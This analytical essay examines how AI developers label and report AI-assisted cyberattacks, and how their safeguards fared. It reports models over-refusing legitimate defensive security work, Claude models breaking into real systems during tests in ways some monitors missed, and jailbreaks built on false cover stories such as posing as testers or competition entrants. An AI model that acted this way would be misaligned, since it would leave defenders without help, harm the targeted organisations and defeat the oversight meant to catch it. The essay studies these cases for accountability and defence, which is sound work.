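### Which measures depended on the misuse label

OpenAI justified its safeguards by what its model could do and did not mention the 2025 campaign. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the strict safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Request-level blocking and identity checks would therefore probably have arrived whatever cause people had assigned to the campaign. However, OpenAI's omission is only weak evidence that the campaign had no influence, because it had been public for nearly three months and OpenAI's staff had surely heard of it.

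The misuse label explains the bans much better, since a ban targets the user, not the model. The models' growing abilities were reason enough to build classifiers, but research on misuse influenced what Anthropic's classifiers look for. Guru and colleagues reported that their study of banned accounts had led the company to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and to develop signals for attacks that an agent carries out over many steps.

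Neither company has described training its models to test claims of authorisation. OpenAI's refusal training covers "clearly malicious" requests, and the operators of the 2025 campaign had taken care to keep their requests from being clearly malicious.

### Evidence that the safeguards work

In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases. US government researchers tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The figure shows that Anthropic can close a known gap quickly, but it is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle a cover story that nobody has reported yet.

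Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026 and noted that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harm. All the attackers in its report used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is consistent with the safeguards working, but Fable 5 had been generally available for only about two months, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. Attackers may also have stayed with the other models because those were good enough, in which case the safeguards moved the attacks to those models without preventing them.

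Attackers can also get round bans and identity checks. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who used only stolen keys, had no account of their own to ban, yet pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. GTG-50020, the group that attacked AI companies, used bots to open accounts on currency exchanges and marketplaces and pass their automated identity checks. It also directed people to lookalike verification sites and captured their sessions once they had proved who they were. A state-sponsored group could presumably use similar methods to join a verification programme, though the requirement for accreditation or published work would slow it down.

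Neither developer has published how often its models accept disguised malicious tasks now compared with 2025, so the public cannot tell how much the new measures would have reduced the campaign.

### Defenders blocked by mistake

Safeguards against hacking also stop some of the people trying to prevent it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending live systems against professional attackers in a competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them (vague or evasive answers counted as refusals). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent. The models refused some of the most useful requests most often, including 43.8 percent of those about making systems harder to attack.

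Telling the models that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers reworded requests to remove these mentions, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. However, part of the fall could be chance, because the researchers seem to have reworded only the refused requests, and a model may answer a request on the second attempt after refusing it on the first.

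The models in the study date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Models that already treated claims of authorisation as suspect refused to help honest defenders, yet a year later a false claim helped get Claude to attack real companies. An alignment remedy that only made models treat such claims with more suspicion would therefore not be enough, and could block more defenders. A model needs a way to check whether the claim is true, which a conversation rarely provides.

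After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models it had tried, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was among them.

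Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier that stopped the Amazon technique also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic expects even approved members of its verification programme to have some requests wrongly blocked. It has not published how often this happens, so nobody outside the company can compare the burden on defenders with the benefit.

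### A worked example: thirty targets

An invented example shows how to compare safeguards without choosing a label. Suppose operators attack 30 organisations. For each one, there is a 0.8 chance that the model complies, a 0.8 chance that detection comes too late, and a 0.2 chance that the network is exploitable. If these are independent, the expected number of breaches is:

30 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.84

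The factors multiply because a breach needs all three, so halving any one of them halves the result, to 1.92. This is true whether the safeguard that halved the factor was a remedy for misuse, alignment failure or security failure.

A developer can make its model less compliant once and protect every target, but it will probably also block more honest testers. Halving the chance that a network is exploitable takes work at each organisation. If that work cost $100,000 per network, doing it for 30 networks would cost $3 million, but nobody knows in advance which 30 the operators will choose. Doing it for 3,000 likely targets would cost $300 million, though it would also protect them against attackers who use another company's model or no AI at all. Where to act depends on these tradeoffs and on what each party can achieve.

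### When one cover story defeats two safeguards

The example assumed that the model's compliance and the late detection were independent, which is unlikely. In 2025 the operators' requests looked like a tester's work to Claude and to anyone monitoring its use. Anthropic wrote that deceiving the model let the group "fly under the radar" for long enough to launch its campaign.

In the extreme case, the same cover stories defeat both safeguards, so detection comes too late in exactly the cases where the model complies. The chance that both fail is then 0.8 instead of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the expected number of breaches rises to 30 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8.

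| Improvement | Expected breaches if independent | Expected breaches if the same stories defeat both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.84 | 4.8 |
| Compliance halved | 1.92 | 2.4 |
| Compliance and late detection halved | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| Compliance and exploitable networks halved | 0.96 | 1.2 |

In the last column, halving late detection adds nothing once compliance has been halved, because any story that still deceives the model also gets past the monitoring. Patching keeps its full value because a server flaw does not depend on what anyone told Claude.

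Real safeguards probably fall between the two columns. The monitoring that caught the operators in 2025 responded to sustained activity, which no cover story could hide completely. A developer that already runs a classifier on each request might therefore gain more from linking accounts or tracking request volume than from adding a second classifier on the same text.

The 30 attacks may also succeed or fail together, because the operators use the same story on all of them. Suppose compliance and late detection are again independent of each other, but each has the same outcome for every target. The average stays at 3.84 breaches, but a campaign now has a 64 percent chance of six expected breaches and a 36 percent chance of none. A developer could have a good record, stopping nine campaigns out of 25, and still face a serious attack the next week.

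### Whether the label still matters

A developer with enough layers of protection arguably does not need to settle what kind of failure an attack was. Anthropic calls its approach "defense in depth", meaning that it combines safeguards that would each be inadequate alone. It uses access controls, safety training, classifiers and later analysis of usage, so it has at least one safeguard for each label. Its draft scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find, without considering the cause of the failure. The 2025 cover story would probably score high on ease of finding, since pretending to be a tester is an obvious tactic.

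This is a good argument for having several safeguards, but it assumes that they do not all fail for the same reason. To check that assumption, a developer has to investigate why each one failed. A developer satisfied with "misuse" as the explanation may never do so, even if it has nothing to gain from that label.

Others can reply that labels influence budgets, research and law. Anthropic's behaviour gives this some support. It called the 2025 campaign misuse and responded with bans and better detection. After the 2026 test incidents, which it came to see as partly an alignment problem, it studied its models closely. But the test incidents also had no malicious user to ban, so Anthropic would have had to examine its models whatever it called the problem.

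On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Restricting who may use a model addresses misuse, but the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that restricting access to these two would have prevented little. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on the new classifier.

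The label therefore matters more for which failures a developer studies than for which safeguards it should have. Anthropic replayed its 2026 test incidents to find out why its models acted as they did. A developer could do the same after every serious jailbreak, including those it has already classified as misuse.

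## What developers gain and lose by the label they choose

The developer is usually the first to label an incident. When Anthropic publicly labeled the 2025 campaign as misuse, it alone had the logs of what the operators typed and what Claude did. It also chose which details to publish and when. A developer may have reasons to prefer one label to another, and its published reports give some evidence of whether those reasons influence its choice.

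### How developers make threat reports

A threat report describes malicious uses of a developer's models that the developer has found and stopped. Monitoring or a tip leads investigators to an account, and they read its logs, ban it and alert partners. The developer later chooses some cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found.

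Outsiders sometimes have part of the evidence. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI (2025) matched some ChatGPT accounts with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. The hackers had registered at least one account with an email address they reportedly also used for phishing.

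Logs can also mislead the developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that a romance-scam network might be making thousands of dollars a day, but warned that the figure came from the scammers' own messages to ChatGPT. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a propaganda team that asked ChatGPT to find incidents the team could take credit for, even if it had played no part in them. A developer that trusted its logs completely could publish such claims as fact.

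### Four companies' reports compared

Anthropic's cyber reports are mostly about break-ins. OpenAI's 2026 reports have featured scams and influence campaigns, in which people hide who they are to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a fake Russian think tank and fake journalists from Iran, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other had links to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

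OpenAI depends on data centres and on its users' trust, so it had a commercial interest in exposing both campaigns, although neither had attracted much attention. Its stated aim was to help governments, industry and the public recognise foreign manipulation. That is a good reason to publish, but it applies equally to campaigns on subjects that don't affect OpenAI.

Google can report on attacks that involve other companies' tools because it has evidence beyond its own model's logs. The May issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also used evidence from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the November issue describes suspected North Korean hackers who altered a settings file for Claude Code so that the program downloaded malware when it started. Microsoft's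 2026 report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks also drew on what Microsoft could see on the victims' machines. A company has less reason to excuse a failure in a competitor's product than in its own, though it may have more reason to exaggerate the competitor's failure.

Anthropic published no technical indicators in November 2025 but included them in September 2026. Martin contrasted this with OpenAI's reporting. The two companies' reports differ partly because they chose different kinds of cases. An influence campaign leaves posts and fake websites, while a break-in leaves malware.

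None of these companies' reports makes it easy to tell how common misuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted over 40 networks since February 2024, but these were the ones OpenAI had chosen to report. Developers have given more precise figures for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a developer's model. Anthropic reported that the largest such operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Google reported an attack with over 100 million prompts, according to the ITmedia article *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*.

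The developer is the victim in distillation, so large numbers don't embarrass it. An innocent explanation is also possible, since requests are easier to count than break-ins. But Anthropic could publish the total number of accounts it has banned for malicious hacking, not just the 832 in its study.

The companies also differ in how they describe their safeguards. Google has described a failure in some detail. An attacker asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be in a hacking competition, got useful information, and kept using the same excuse for several weeks.

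OpenAI has put more emphasis on refusals. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters in October 2025 that "our safeguards worked as intended" when requests became clearly malicious, according to Scripps News. But ambiguous requests are harder to handle. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-speaking operators who sought help with malware one step at a time after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests. In the report Flossman was discussing, OpenAI placed much threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that might be innocent.

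| Company | Cases it features | Technical indicators | Figures on scale | Failures of its own safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One spying campaign | None | About 30 targets | The cover story and the splitting of tasks |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | The most notable cases in seven areas of harm | Yes | Figures for each case and for distillation, but no total for misuse | Little on why Claude helped the hackers |
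| OpenAI, 2026 | Mostly scams and influence campaigns | Mostly fake companies, websites and posts | Ratings of each influence campaign's reach | Emphasis on refusals, with some examples of help |
| Google | Attacks using Gemini and other companies' tools | Names of malware and attack software | Over 100 million prompts in one distillation attack | The false hacking competition |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | The hotel Wi-Fi attacks | Yes | AI in "a significant portion" of operations | None, since it did not name the model |

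### What each label offers a developer

Calling an incident "misuse" places the fault with an adversary, and reporting it also shows that the developer caught someone. Anthropic called its safety measures "generally effective" in the opening paragraph of its report on the 2025 campaign, without saying how often Claude had refused the operators. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government put the refusal in its headline, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). To its credit, OpenAI also disclosed that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model, and that the same user had got ChatGPT to edit progress reports on other such operations.

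The label also has drawbacks. It shows the public that criminals find the product useful and strengthens the case for identity checks, which may put off honest customers.

Calling a campaign "AI-orchestrated" warns of a threat and also advertises what a model can do. Anthropic credited the 2025 campaign with "multiple firsts" and argued in the same report that the abilities used in it make Claude crucial for defence. The security blog mbgsec objected that the report "sells" a very advanced threat without enough evidence.

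Google has combined warnings with advertising more openly. In November 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting a security product that runs on Gemini. Two months earlier, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*, Google had found that people remained involved in attacks and that many of the AI techniques were still being tested.

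Anthropic's account of AI-orchestrated attacks can be accurate even though the company sells AI for defending against them. Anthropic also published facts that make its product look less capable, including that Claude invented findings. In September 2026 it added that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human had directed every step.

Calling an attack an "alignment failure" suggests a fault in the product itself, so a company that lets Claude work on its network might worry about what else the model would do. If a victim sued, a developer's admission of poor training would probably help their case more than an account of how a skilled criminal misused the model. Regulators may also react, as the US government did when it imposed export controls after researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's diagnosis can also affect its legal duties,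 because one kind of reportable incident in California depends on whether a model deceived its developer.

The label "security failure" could make customers worry about their own data. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic pointed out in two cases that the attackers had stolen keys from its customers and had not compromised its systems. OpenAI called the claims about ChatGPT users' data "entirely false" and treated them as an attempt to harm its reputation. Both companies may be right about the facts, but they clearly care about this distinction.

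### Reasons to be candid

An incentive to choose a label is not evidence that a developer chose it for that reason. Internal messages in which staff discussed the disadvantages of each label would be better evidence. The developers' stated reasons are more public-spirited. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had a responsibility to disclose malicious uses of its services, and in 2025 that it wanted to help others strengthen their defences.

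Developers also have selfish reasons to be candid. Security experts received Anthropic's 2026 report, which included indicators of compromise, much better than the 2025 one. Outsiders with their own evidence may be able to contradict a false account, as Microsoft could have done with the hotel attacks. The law sometimes requires a report, and a developer that misled a regulator would risk legal penalties as well as embarrassment.

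David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, thinks these incentives may be too weak. Martin reported his prediction that some news coverage would say Claude had been used for bad things without mentioning that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote. He has a professional interest in such work, but he is right about the problem, because a developer that never looks for misuse has none to report and avoids the bad headlines.

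### Whether later reports also say "manipulated"

In its full report on the 2025 campaign, Anthropic wrote three times that the attackers had manipulated Claude or Claude Code, and twice that they had induced Claude to do something. In the web summary, it also wrote that they had tricked Claude. These words make the model sound like another victim. If Anthropic used them mainly to protect its product, we would expect them in its later reports too.

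They are missing from the cyber cases in the September 2026 report, where attackers mostly "used" or "directed" Claude. This counts against the idea that Anthropic routinely excuses its model. But the facts may have been different, since Anthropic describes a cover story in the 2025 campaign and none in the case of GTG-20006, the group with apparent ties to Russian intelligence. Two reports are also a small sample.

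The newer wording is less flattering to Claude but also less informative. Readers cannot tell from "used" whether Claude was deceived, objected and gave in, or helped at the first request. Anthropic was more informative in its account of the propagandist, who wanted to grade a radio station's staff partly on their politics. Claude flagged the political weighting, and the user kept it under a neutral label. A similar sentence about each hacking case would help readers judge whether Claude's disposition to refuse was weak.

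### What Anthropic called its own test incidents

In 2026, Claude broke into real systems during tests. No attacker was involved, so Anthropic could not reasonably call the incidents misuse. It first described them as "closer to operational failures" and put most of the blame on a misconfigured test environment built by an outside partner. When Anthropic later called Claude's behaviour misaligned, it explained that its first analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

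Anthropic's first label did not fault the model, but Anthropic then replaced it with a more damaging one and published the transcript of the worst incident. It admitted that it had not found misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release audits. It also disclosed that some of its new monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this if it only wanted to protect its product.

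However, Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it found in its assessment that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also cited the difficulty of testing alignment as a reason to support a coordinated approach to the pace of AI development. The label "alignment failure" may therefore lose Anthropic some customers while also supporting a policy it favours.

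Anthropic uses other labels when there is no attacker, but an honest company would do the same, because the facts are different. A more revealing case would involve both a malicious user and a model that ignored warning signs. GTG-20006, whose agents rewrote malware to evade detection, might be one. Anthropic's account of that group contains no replays and none of Claude's reasoning. We would expect this if the label "misuse" discouraged further questions, but it could equally be because one team investigates attackers and another studies models.

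### Investigators with access to the logs

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the test incidents. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR gets access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

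The arrangement was useful before METR had published anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other incident as serious. METR could check a sample of that review, which would be worthwhile because the review used a Claude model to look for misconduct by other Claude models.

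METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent. The logs of a spying campaign would also be harder to share with outsiders than those of a test, because they may contain victims' secrets and evidence for the police. But an investigator who wants to know why Claude complied mainly needs the operators' claims, the tasks each instance received and Claude's reasoning. Anthropic could remove victims' names and stolen data from the logs and let the investigator read the rest on its premises.

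### Templates, protection and the order of facts

A common template would make reports easier to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI already rate influence campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. OpenAI, for example, put the fake Russian think tank in category five and the network behind the false claims about ChatGPT in category one. A template for hacking cases could include how often the model refused, what got past its refusals, how long detection took, and how many accounts the developer banned for similar activity in the same period. The number of bans would show readers how small a selection of cases they were seeing.

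Developers would probably answer such questions more freely if a disclosure could not be used against them in court. The European code offers some of this protection. But broad protection could shelter a negligent company. A narrower rule would protect only the disclosure, so victims could still sue using other evidence. It would also withdraw the protection if the developer had concealed a failure it knew about.

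Developers could also state the facts before the causes. "The attackers manipulated Claude" combines what people did with a theory of why the model complied. A developer could first report that account holders claimed to work for security firms, that Claude refused a given number of their requests, and that it then scanned networks, wrote exploits and copied data. The developer could then explain why it thinks this happened, what evidence it has and how confident it is. Developers could still leave out awkward facts, so this approach would work best if an outside investigator could compare the report with the logs.
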